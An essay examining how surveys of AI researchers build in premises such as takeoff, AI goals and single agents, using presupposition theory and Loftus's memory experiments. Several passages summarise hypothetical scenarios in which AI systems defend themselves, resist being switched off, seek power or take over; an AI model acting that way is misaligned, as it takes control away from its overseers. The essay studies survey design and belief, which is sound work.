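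The nine statements came from 42 interviews by Vael Gates, who had presented AI researchers with standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field used Claude, a language model, to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the nine most common into statements. This is a good way to find out what people dispute, since it starts from what researchers said rather than what the survey's author imagined they would say. But a premise that none of the 42 interviewees objected to could not get onto the list, and one that only a single interviewee questioned probably didn't either. Field acknowledges the limited list of objections as a weakness of the study. For instance, respondents could say whether AGI was too far away to worry about and whether existing methods could produce it, but no statement covered whether anyone would ever build it.

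Field did look for agreement among the answers, and reports these main points of consensus:

- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
- Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.
- 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake.

None of these survey results comes close to unanimity. A bare majority, 51%, agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field describes support for the statement about moral patients as similar across professions, but the averages were 4.29 among AI safety researchers, 3.29 among academics and 3.21 in industry.

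To explain the disagreement, Field drew a network of beliefs, linking two beliefs only if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The network suggested two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. A statement that everyone rated the same would have no links, because its correlations would be undefined. The statement that researchers should be concerned stayed in the network despite the 77% agreement, since its ratings still varied. The statement about moral patients was more divisive but is missing because it had little correlation with the others. So a belief may be absent from such a network because nobody disputes it, or because people dispute it for reasons unrelated to the other statements.

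The survey is more informative about agreement within a profession. The average rating for "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" was 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics. Almost none of the safety researchers seem to have disputed that an off switch might fail. In a survey of them alone, the statement could have explained very little of the difference between respondents, but including academics revealed a major difference between the two groups.

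However, the safety researchers' averages probably come from very few people. All nine are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places (1.29 is 9/7, 1.86 is 13/7, 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests a group of seven. If so, their ratings of the off switch statement add up to 9, which means either six 1s and one 3, or five 1s and two 2s. None of the seven agreed with it, but if one of the 1s had been a 5, the average would have been 1.86. Most of the safety researchers had also come through the same fellowship in Cambridge. Their average is therefore weak evidence about what safety researchers in general believe.

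### When agreement is hard to classify

People sometimes agree with the same statement but mean different things by it. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. They may not have contradicted themselves, since someone can be concerned about a risk and still think that others exaggerate it, but they probably didn't mean by "concerned" what the safety researchers meant. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the community should use. If everyone had agreed with a statement about AGI, the survey would have recorded agreement on its wording, but not whether everyone accepted the particular reading that an argument usually needs.

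The answer options matter as well. Suppose every respondent puts the probability of a takeoff at 60%. Their answers to a question about probability would show that they share serious doubts, which would be hidden if they could only agree or disagree that a takeoff will happen. Michael and colleagues told respondents to choose "weakly agree" if they leaned even slightly that way, and reported weak and full agreement together. Under those rules, all these respondents would count as agreeing. Anyone who then treated the takeoff as certain in an argument that multiplies probabilities would overestimate the risk by two thirds.

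In other cases a premise looks undisputed only because the people who doubt it keep quiet. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold another. An anonymous survey can reveal such hidden doubt better than papers or conference talks can. For example, 67% of respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey agreed that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents predicted on average. Michael and colleagues suggest that the critics may be less likely to voice their views in public.

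AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports similar misjudgements among about 125 researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researchers rated statements of the form "I think X" and later "I think the community believes X". Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable. They accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues considered promising.

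These results do not prove that anyone was hiding an opinion. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, recruited participants through posts on two online forums, so the respondents may have judged the community's views correctly and been wrong only about the people who replied. Even where doubters do stay silent, a survey will detect their doubt only if its authors suspect it and ask about it, and authors who choose questions from disputes they have heard will miss it.

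Some premises are not worth asking about. Every argument about AI risk assumes that computers exist, but there is no need to ask AI researchers about that. Leaving out a premise is a problem only if it might be false and the conclusion would change much without it. "There will be a takeoff" plausibly meets both conditions, while "computers exist" fails the first. The results of a survey that asks about neither can't show this difference, so its designers have to judge which premises are worth a question before they have any answers.

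## How a question assumes its own premises

The question "How long will takeoff last?" presupposes that there will be a takeoff. Logicians have worked out how questions presuppose such claims. Psychologists and pollsters have measured how readily people go along with them, partly by asking about barns, school buses and laws that did not exist.

### Direct and corrective answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* explains that in 1976 the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel defined a question's presuppositions as the statements that must be true if any direct answer to it is to be true. A direct answer, in their words, "completely, but just completely, answers the question", but it can be false. "Jimmy Carter was" and "Gerald Ford was" are both direct answers to "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", though only the first is true. "Someone over three inches tall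 was" is true, but most theorists would not count it as an answer. The question presupposes that the USA had exactly one President that year.

Someone who rejects a question's presupposition can deny it by giving a corrective answer. The direct answers to "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" are yes and no, and a corrective answer is "The meeting did not take place". The corrective answer to "How long will takeoff last?" is "There will be no such event".

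Answer options can create a presupposition by themselves. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain or in Germany?", read as a choice of three, presupposes that Jones lives in one of those countries, and anyone who knows that Jones lives in France has to correct it. In general, if an item offers the options A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ and no others, then:

the item presupposes P if and only if A₁ implies P, A₂ implies P, … and Aₙ implies P

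Adding one answer option can remove a survey question's presupposition. If the options for the length of takeoff are "under a year", "one to ten years" and "over ten years", each implies that there will be a takeoff. Adding "there will be no takeoff" removes that presupposition, even though the wording of the question stays the same. Philosophers disagree about whether every question has a definite set of direct answers, but a closed survey item does, because its designer lists them.

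Certain words tend to signal a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) mentions definite descriptions, such as "the king of France", and factive verbs, such as "regret". Negating a sentence often leaves its presuppositions intact. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives the example "Sam does not regret voting for Nader". Someone who says this takes for granted that Sam voted for Nader, as would someone who says that Sam does regret it. This makes "no" a poor way to object to a question's premise. A lifelong non-smoker who answers "no" to "Have you stopped smoking?" may be right in a strict logical sense, but whoever reads the answer will probably count them as a smoker.

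### How unchallenged claims become shared assumptions

Stalnaker treats presupposition as an attitude of speakers rather than a property of sentences. Speakers presuppose a claim when they treat it as part of the common ground of a conversation. In the simplest case, the common ground consists of beliefs that everyone in the conversation holds, that everyone believes everyone holds, and so on. An undisputed premise need not be common ground in this sense, because people can share a belief without realising it. A claim can also be common ground even if nobody believes it, because speakers sometimes adopt an assumption temporarily or join in a pretence.

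A speaker can add a claim to the common ground without asserting it. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that Alice has a sister, but he will normally conclude that she does and carry on with the conversation. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this accommodation. When a remark requires a presupposition that is missing, he wrote, the presupposition comes into existence at once, "provided that nobody objects". Lewis pointed out that this is why it sounds odd to say that all Fred's children are asleep and then add that Fred has children. The listener already accepted that Fred has children on hearing that they were asleep.

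Lewis added that the rule holds only within certain limits. *Lewis*, a set of notes for an MIT philosophy course, suggests one possible limit: people may accept a presupposition that fills a gap in their beliefs, but it is less clear that they would give up an existing belief for it. Bob easily accepts that Alice has a sister because he has no view about her family. A cousin who knew that Alice was an only child would probably object.

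A questionnaire makes it harder to object to a question's premise. Lewis imagines a listener breaking in with "But France has three kings!", whereas someone filling in a form has nobody to interrupt. If the form has no room for objections, a doubter who picks a length for takeoff is recorded the same way as a believer. A headline such as "Experts expect takeoff to last ten years" then spreads the assumption to readers who never saw the question.

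Objecting can also be socially awkward. ICAR, a French linguistics laboratory, gives the example of a politician who is asked about corruption in the party and replies that there are no proven cases. This turns a routine interview into an argument, and ICAR quotes the linguist Oswald Ducrot, who thought listeners always take such an objection as aggressive. An anonymous online form presumably removes most of that awkwardness, but objecting still takes the extra work of explaining what is wrong with the question.

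### Leading questions, suppositions and definitions

A leading question nudges people towards a particular answer, but it doesn't have to presuppose anything they might reject. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, describes interviews with 40 people about headaches. Some were asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?", and others were asked the same question with "occasionally" instead. Neither version presupposes that the person gets headaches, because anyone who doesn't can say no. Yet the "frequently" group reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week, and the "occasionally" group reported 0.7. A question can also presuppose a claim without favouring any answer. For example, "How long will takeoff last?" presupposes that takeoff will happen, but doesn't push anyone towards a short or long estimate.

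Some questions do both. In a study by Harris that Loftus cites, people asked how tall a basketball player was guessed about 79 inches on average, while people asked how short the player was guessed about 69.

An explicit supposition asks people to reason from a claim without accepting it. A firm doubter can honestly answer the question "Suppose there is a takeoff. How long would it last?" They might say that it would take decades, and might also want to add that there won't be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses replies that deny the supposition, using the question "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply that Ann is not coming dispels the issue but does not resolve it as the questioner intended.

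The main advantage of using a supposition in a survey is that the premise stays visible. Its weakness is that people who quote the results may drop the word "suppose". A median of ten years among respondents who were asked to imagine a takeoff does not show how many of them expect one.

A definition, by contrast, only fixes what a word means. Someone can define a unicorn as a horse with a single horn and still be certain that none exist. The question "Where do Scotland's unicorns sleep?" presupposes that Scotland has unicorns, but "How many unicorns live in Scotland?" does not, as long as zero is an acceptable answer. A survey may therefore define its terms carefully and still presuppose that something fits the definition. If nothing does, respondents can accept the definition and still have no correct answer to the question that follows it.

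### The denial test

Anyone can check an item for presuppositions in three steps:

1. Write down what must be true for at least one of the answer options to be correct.
2. Deny it.
3. See whether a respondent who denies it has an option to choose.

A survey might ask "How do you usually travel to work?" and offer the options "by car", "by public transport", "by bicycle" and "on foot". An option can be correct only if the respondent has a job, travels to it, and usually does so in one of these four ways. The first claim is false for someone unemployed, the second for someone who works from home, and the third for, say, a motorcyclist. None of these people has an option to choose, so the item fails the test on each claim.

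Adding "other" gives all three people something to tick, but analysts cannot tell their situations apart, and an analyst who takes "other" to mean other vehicles will overestimate the number of motorcycles. The third step should therefore also require the option to record what the respondent denies, as "I do not have a job" and "I work from home" do.

"Don't know" is no better than "other" for a person who works from home, because they aren't unsure how they get to work. A neutral midpoint may be worse. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith used follow-up questions to find out whether people who had chosen the midpoint of a scale were neutral or had no opinion. The vast majority had no opinion and had chosen the midpoint as a face-saving way of saying so. Someone who thinks a question makes no sense could easily choose the midpoint too, and the analyst would record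 them as a moderate.

The test can only catch premises that someone thinks to deny. Every item presupposes countless things, such as that the respondent exists, and the only ones worth denying are those that a sensible person might deny. The test also cannot reveal a premise that the survey leaves out. But it takes a minute or two per item and requires no data, so a designer can run it before sending out the survey.

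### Barns and school buses

In four 1975 experiments with 490 participants, Loftus tested whether a presupposition in one question could affect what people later remembered. The groups she describes were students at the University of Washington, who watched a short film and then answered written questions about it.

In the first experiment, 150 students watched a driver fail to stop at a stop sign and cause a five-car collision. Loftus asked half of them how fast the car was going "when it ran the stop sign" and the other half how fast it was going "when it turned right". A few minutes later, 53% of the first group and 35% of the second said they had seen a stop sign. Since there was one, the earlier question may simply have helped people remember it.

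The other experiments used false presuppositions. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class and then answered a question about the leader of "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the students asked about four remembered an average of 6.4 demonstrators, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.85. In the next experiment, 150 students watched a film of a car accident, and half of them answered a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn". The film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of those whose question had not mentioned it.

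Perhaps merely reading the word "barn" was enough. Loftus checked this in the fourth experiment, which had three groups of 50. One group got direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another got questions that presupposed the same things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The third, the control group, got neither. A week later everyone answered the direct questions, and these percentages said yes:

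| Not in the film | Control | Direct question first | Presupposition first |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the country road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the pram | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

The difference between the control group and the direct-question group was not statistically significant, so merely mentioning an object may have had little effect, but presupposing it clearly had one. An even smaller change in wording mattered in another study Loftus reports, in which 100 students watched a film of an accident and answered questions beginning either "Did you see a …" or "Did you see the …". Those who got "the" were more likely to say they had seen the object, whether or not it had appeared.

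The question about the sports car passing the barn is closer to "How long will takeoff last?" than yes-or-no questions such as the one about children getting on the school bus. Any speed given as an answer implies that there was a barn, but a student who saw no school bus could truthfully circle "no."

In Loftus's experiment, about 83% of the students who got the barn question did not report a barn a week later, but their speed estimates would have looked no different from those of the students who did. So an answer to a survey question is weak evidence that the person believes what the question presupposes. Loftus does not report how many students, if any, objected to the barn when they first read the question.

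Students who have watched a brief film can check a question's presuppositions against their memory of it. David Dodd, a psychologist at the University of Utah, thought the interesting case was a presupposition that might be true but that the listener cannot independently check. Every question about the future has presuppositions of this kind.

### Lists of problems and invented laws

A list of answer options can shape answers even when people are free to give one that isn't on it. *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?* (Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel, 2020) describes an experiment that Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published in 1987 on the most important problem facing the United States. The experiment used a split-ballot design, in which different respondents get different versions of a question. Some of the roughly 350 respondents answered an open question in their own words.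 The rest were offered four problems that few people would have thought of, and were told they could name a different one if they preferred. The four were the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution.

Only about 2% of people asked the open question named any of the four problems, but 60% of those given the list chose one. The share naming the quality of public schools was 1% with the open question and 32% with the list. The question with the list allowed other answers, and 39% of respondents gave one, so it did not presuppose that the most important problem was on the list. It therefore passes the denial test, even though most people chose from the list.

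Open questions also limit answers. Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important events and changes of the previous half-century. About 1% of people mentioned the invention of the computer unprompted, but 30% chose it from a list. Many who didn't mention it probably hadn't thought the question covered inventions. The usual open question about national problems similarly limits people to "this country" and "today". Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found that people expressed more concern about global warming when asked a new version of it.

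Schuman and Scott deliberately chose an extreme list. With more sensible lists, open and closed questions often agree fairly well. Silber and colleagues conclude from the early experiments that both formats produced informative, high-quality data. They also cite a 2003 online experiment on the most important problem facing the internet, in which the two formats produced similar rankings.

In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of the respondents gave an opinion. When interviewers first explicitly offered people the chance to say they had no opinion, the share fell to about one in ten.

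Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, tested this in Britain. In August 2006, Ipsos MORI interviewers visited about ten people in each of 210 constituencies and asked how far they supported or opposed a bill that Parliament was supposedly considering. A random half heard about a "Monetary Control Bill" and the rest about an "Agricultural Trade Bill", both invented. In the first group 15% took a position, and in the second 11% did. Another fifth to a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose", which in most cases was probably a polite "don't know". YouGov later reused the Public Affairs Act in a British poll. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reports that 18% gave an opinion, 9% on each side.

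These people seem to have guessed what the bill was for and applied their real political views to it, rather than answering at random. Sturgis and Smith found that Labour voters were more likely than others to support the Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because they took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries. A pollster's question about a bill is normally good evidence that the bill exists, and nobody can keep track of everything before Parliament. In Lewis's terms, respondents accommodated the presupposition that the bill existed.

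### Would experts object?

In all these experiments, many people answered within the frame they were given. But the participants were students or members of the public, and none were selected for expertise in the subject. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most citizens have a mixture of partly consistent ideas rather than ready-made opinions as specific as the ones surveys ask for, and that the question affects which ideas come to mind. Specialists have thought about their field for years, so they are more likely to have a definite view already, including that the question is a bad one. If the survey has a comment box, some will use it, as some AI researchers have.

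The British results suggest two opposing influences on experts, who tend to have both knowledge of a subject and interest in it. Respondents who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to give an opinion on the invented bills, though the effect was clear only for the Agricultural Trade Bill. Those who said they were more interested in politics were more likely to give one, perhaps because they felt that someone like them ought to have a view. Even someone who knows a great deal about machine learning may not have a settled opinion about events decades away.

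The AI surveys offer some indirect evidence. In the AI Impacts survey, the form of a question had a large effect on experts' estimates, but this does not show that experts will accept a false presupposition. The survey by Michael and colleagues is better evidence, because few language researchers marked an item as ill-posed even when many had complained about its wording.

A survey of AI researchers could measure the effect directly. A random half would get "How long will takeoff last?" with only lengths of time as options, and the other half would get the same options plus "there will be no takeoff". Both halves would have a comment box. If 15% of the second group chose the extra option, but only 3% of the first group skipped the item or wrote that there would be no takeoff, then the survey would have counted about four in five of the first group's doubters as believers. The true share might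 be somewhat lower, because offering an option also attracts people who would not have thought of it, as Schuman and Scott found with public schools.

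## Premises in the words goal, agent and takeoff

"How long will takeoff last?" is an invented question, and writers of real AI risk questionnaires are usually more careful. They ask respondents to "assume" a premise, or they offer a probability scale that includes zero. But they still have to describe the future in a sentence or two, and that description can contain premises that some researchers reject.

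One scenario in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) contains three premises: the system has goals, it is one agent, and the takeoff is fast. The scenario starts "A single AI system with goals that are hostile to humanity quickly becomes" and ends with the system capable of dominating the world. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made this combination famous, so there was good reason to include it. But a respondent who thinks the scenario unlikely might be rejecting any of the three premises.

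### Goals that are "not set right"

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues described eleven scenarios to 1,345 researchers and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. In one, a powerful AI system "has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". In another, "AI systems with the wrong goals" become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. These scenarios ranked seventh and tenth by concern, though more than 30% of respondents thought each of the eleven deserved substantial or extreme concern.

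By the denial test, the item does not strictly presuppose that AI systems will have goals, because a respondent who denies this can truthfully answer "no concern". But someone who expects AI systems to have goals, and trusts engineers to set them correctly, would give the same answer. Respondents could also say "I don't understand". Between 2 and 22 people did so for each scenario, under 2% of the total, and Grace and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

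Denying that AI systems have goals may sound eccentric, but it depends on what having a goal involves. Imagine a customer service assistant that its developers trained by rewarding it whenever a customer rated a chat highly. Whether high ratings are the assistant's goal depends on the reading:

| Reading of "goal" | High ratings are the assistant's goal if |
|---|---|
| Useful description | Assuming that it wants high ratings is a good way to predict what it does |
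| Internal representation | Something inside it stands for the rating and steers its choices |
| Consistent preferences | Its choices fit together as if it ranked all outcomes by their ratings |
| Training reward | Its developers rewarded it for high ratings |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the first of these ways of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. It works for chess computers, which are easier to predict if we assume they want to win, and to some extent even for thermostats. If "goal" means the training reward, the assistant has the goal by definition, but we can infer little from that about what it will do after training. It may have learned to be polite and brief because such answers usually earned high ratings. It would then stay polite and brief even with a customer who gives top marks for long, rude answers.

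The scenario of goals "not set right" relies on more than one reading of "goal". The word "set" suggests the last reading in the table, because developers can set a training reward and can get it wrong. But a catastrophe also requires a system that keeps steering towards some outcome in situations its training never covered, probably while people are trying to stop it. Such a system must either represent the outcome internally or behave so persistently that describing it as having a goal still predicts what it does in unfamiliar situations. A researcher could be sure that developers will choose bad rewards and still doubt that this will produce such a system.

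### Two problems in Stuart Russell's argument

ESPAI also includes a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces. Russell measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

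Russell then makes two numbered claims. The first is that the system's utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. The second is that any "sufficiently capable" system will want to keep existing and to gather resources, because both help it succeed in its task. Russell adds that when a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. People may care about those other variables, as King Midas cared about things he left out when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

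Suppose a factory has 100 units of effort to divide between output (x) and keeping a river clean (y), so x + y = 100. If the objective is only to maximise x, the best plan is x = 100 and y = 0. But if people value x multiplied by y, that plan is worth nothing to them, while an even split is worth 2,500.

The factory example works even with a weak sense of "goal". An ordinary spreadsheet program would find the same disastrous plan, and it would do nothing to prevent someone from closing it. Russell's second claim requires much more, because it is about a system that takes its own survival into account. So a respondent can accept the point about the river and reject the claim about self-preservation.

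Respondents had to judge the claim about badly specified objectives and the claim about AI systems defending themselves together. When asked "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?", 13% answered that it was among the most important in the field, 41% that it was very important and 32% that it was moderately important. 9% chose "No, not an important problem", and 5% "No, not a real problem". People who rejected the whole argument could say so, but the 86% who saw at least a moderately important problem may include many who worry about badly specified objectives and do not expect AI systems to defend themselves.

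Another ESPAI item supports this interpretation. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. The two results are compatible, since Russell's "sufficiently capable" systems might arrive after 2043, but they make it unsafe to quote the 86% as support for the claim that capable systems will seek power.

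Respondents then rated how hard the problem was, from "much easier" to "much harder" than other problems in AI, so this question does presuppose a problem. About 66 of the 1,322 people who had judged the problem's importance said it was not real. Yet 1,274 people rated its difficulty, only 48 fewer than had judged its importance. If they were all among the same 1,322, then at least a dozen people, even allowing for rounding, rated the difficulty of a problem they had just said did not exist. Experts can evidently go along with a question's presupposition too, at least when their only other choice is to leave the question blank.

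### One agent, many agents or none

Catastrophe scenarios often assume a single, lasting system with its own interests to protect. This is a stronger assumption than that a system chooses actions in pursuit of goals.

Today's AI systems do not fit that description neatly. A company can run thousands of copies of one trained model, each with its own instructions, and shut each copy down when its task is finished. The agent might be the model, one running copy, a team of copies or even the company. Which one counts as the agent affects the argument, because a copy that will stop running in an hour has little reason to gather resources for next year unless its goals depend on what other copies will do with them.

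A similar assumption appears in ESPAI's question about whether users in 2028 will be able to know "the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". Grace and colleagues explained this as the AI correctly describing its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Of the respondents, 26% thought this very unlikely and 35% unlikely. Some may have answered this way because they thought the reasons would exist but stay hidden, and others because they agreed with the language researchers whose objection to Michael and colleagues was that AI systems do not make decisions at all.

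Clarke and colleagues gave respondents more ways to reject the single agent. In August 2020 they sent their survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

| Scenario | Who acts | What the AI systems pursue |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system | Goals hostile to humanity |
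| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Many AI systems | Influence, which they were accidentally trained to seek |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | Many AI systems | Easy-to-measure goals in place of what people care about |
| War | People, in a conflict that AI has made worse | Not specified |
| Misuse | People who use AI to do harm | Not specified |
| Other scenarios | Not specified | Not specified |

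"What failure looks like" is a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The median probabilities for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%, and most of those that respondents described in comments had never appeared in print. Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions, so without the "Other scenarios" option they would have missed much of what their respondents feared.

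The median respondent gave a combined probability of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong things. The figures are rough, since respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. But they show that even in 2020, specialists in AI risk did not all have the same kind of agent in mind.

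The results are less informative about why people doubted a scenario. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They might have come to doubt the single system, its hostile goals or its speed. Clarke and colleagues point out that they may have come to doubt none of these, because the estimates are shares of a fixed total. Someone who starts to worry more about war has to assign a smaller share to the other scenarios.

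### Risk without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler rejected the idea that advanced AI would be a single agent. He expected AI development to produce a growing range of services, each built for particular tasks, with some built to develop new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, without any one system having long-term goals of its own.

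Someone with Drexler's view could have answered Clarke and colleagues' survey quite accurately by favouring war, misuse and "other scenarios". In ESPAI, the same person could have expressed little concern about AI with the wrong goals and extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools. Those two answers together would suggest Drexler's view, though neither would reveal it alone. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so an analyst could count how many people gave both.

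*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, presents a different challenge, because it accepts that AI could permanently deprive humanity of control. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if no AI system tries to seize power. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, also takes the possibility of a sudden catastrophe seriously. He told the interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* that disaster might follow within a month of something like the status quo.

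A respondent who expects gradual disempowerment would have trouble with ESPAI's scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the role of humans, because they expect that outcome from a different cause. Another scenario, in which near-full automation "leaves most people economically powerless", fits better. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the closest match is part 1 of "What failure looks like", in which people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.

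ESPAI's best-known question is much less open to criticism. It asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This does not assume goals, a single agent or a takeoff, and a respondent can answer zero. Drexler's readers and people who fear a hostile superintelligence can all answer accurately. But they can't say which catastrophe they mean, so if they all answer 10%, the survey will record agreement even though they expect very different things.

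A second version of the question specifies a mechanism, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher than that of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% for this version and 5% for the general one, and means of 19.4% and 16.2%. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the more specific description made a catastrophe easier to imagine. AI Impacts fairly describes the finding of at least a 5% median risk as robust across its wordings, but the comparison also suggests that mentioning loss of control may raise estimates.

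The word "agent" also assumes less today than it did when ESPAI began in 2016. Most AI systems then classified images, translated sentences or played games. In late 2026, many AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks such as software projects with little supervision, alone or in teams. A respondent who now denied that AI systems choose actions over many steps would be wrong. But the spread of agents doesn't settle whether they have lasting interests of their own. A system can work for days towards a goal that a customer gave it and have no aims once the work is done. Survey designers who use "agent" can therefore assume that AI systems act over many steps, but they still need to ask whether those systems have lasting interests.

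### Takeoff as a question

ESPAI has three questions about an "intelligence explosion", and each participant received one of them. All three treat a rapid takeoff as something to estimate.

The first presents an argument. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In under five years, this feedback could "cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", which means that a decade's progress would take less than a year. AI Impacts gives the answers of 299 people who were asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

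| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

So doubters had suitable options, and nearly half of the respondents used them. The answers do not show what they doubted, because people could choose "unlikely" for different reasons. One person might think that AI will never do nearly all research. Another might expect it to, but believe that experiments and factories will still take time. A third might accept the feedback and expect it to take twenty years.

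The other two questions begin "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point." In one, respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would then become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. In the other, they estimated the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions, with medians of 10% and 60%. Many respondents evidently expected a great acceleration but not a sudden one. Grace and colleagues found the same medians in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the 60% figure was 50% in 2016.

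A respondent who thinks HLMI will never exist has to set that belief aside to answer these two questions, but can express it elsewhere. In 2023, when participants answered "never" to a question about when HLMI would arrive, Grace and colleagues recorded the answer as 100 million years, so it still counted towards the average curve.

These questions still assume that HLMI arrives at an identifiable point, and that technological progress has one overall rate that people can compare before and after that point. Someone who thinks AI will overtake people at different tasks decades apart may find it hard to say when the two years would begin.

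### One scale from slow to rapid

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, describes possible futures more explicitly in terms of speed. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 1,400 members of the public. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that date, choose each as the best match for reality. On average, experts expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

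In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. It can plan and book a family holiday, and robots in some homes can make coffee. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks.

A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario came close to AGI and that panellists could not choose "none". Its author wanted the slowest option to describe a future in which AI hardly improved. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so panellists who expected slower progress could still choose "slow", and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come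 true.

Since then, AI has advanced so quickly that the slow scenario no longer looks too ambitious. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 still "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", but AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. The objection about the answer options is still partly right, because the figure for "slow" combines a future in which progress stopped in 2025 with one in which AI became a capable assistant. The figure for "rapid" likewise covers everything beyond the rapid scenario, which is probably the more important problem now.

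A single scale also represents uneven progress poorly. AI could solve famous mathematical problems and still be unable to load a dishwasher reliably. The institute acknowledged that panellists might expect slow progress in some capabilities and faster progress in others, but asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best "in sum". Two panellists could therefore agree about every capability and still choose different scenarios because one gives more weight to robots.

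The scenarios also leave out how widely people use AI. The instructions say "we consider the development of AI capabilities, not adoption". That makes the question clearer, but some researchers think adoption matters most. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society over decades, because organisations need time to find uses for it, make it safe and reorganise their work around it. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They also rejected the idea of AI as a separate species of intelligence that people may be unable to control.

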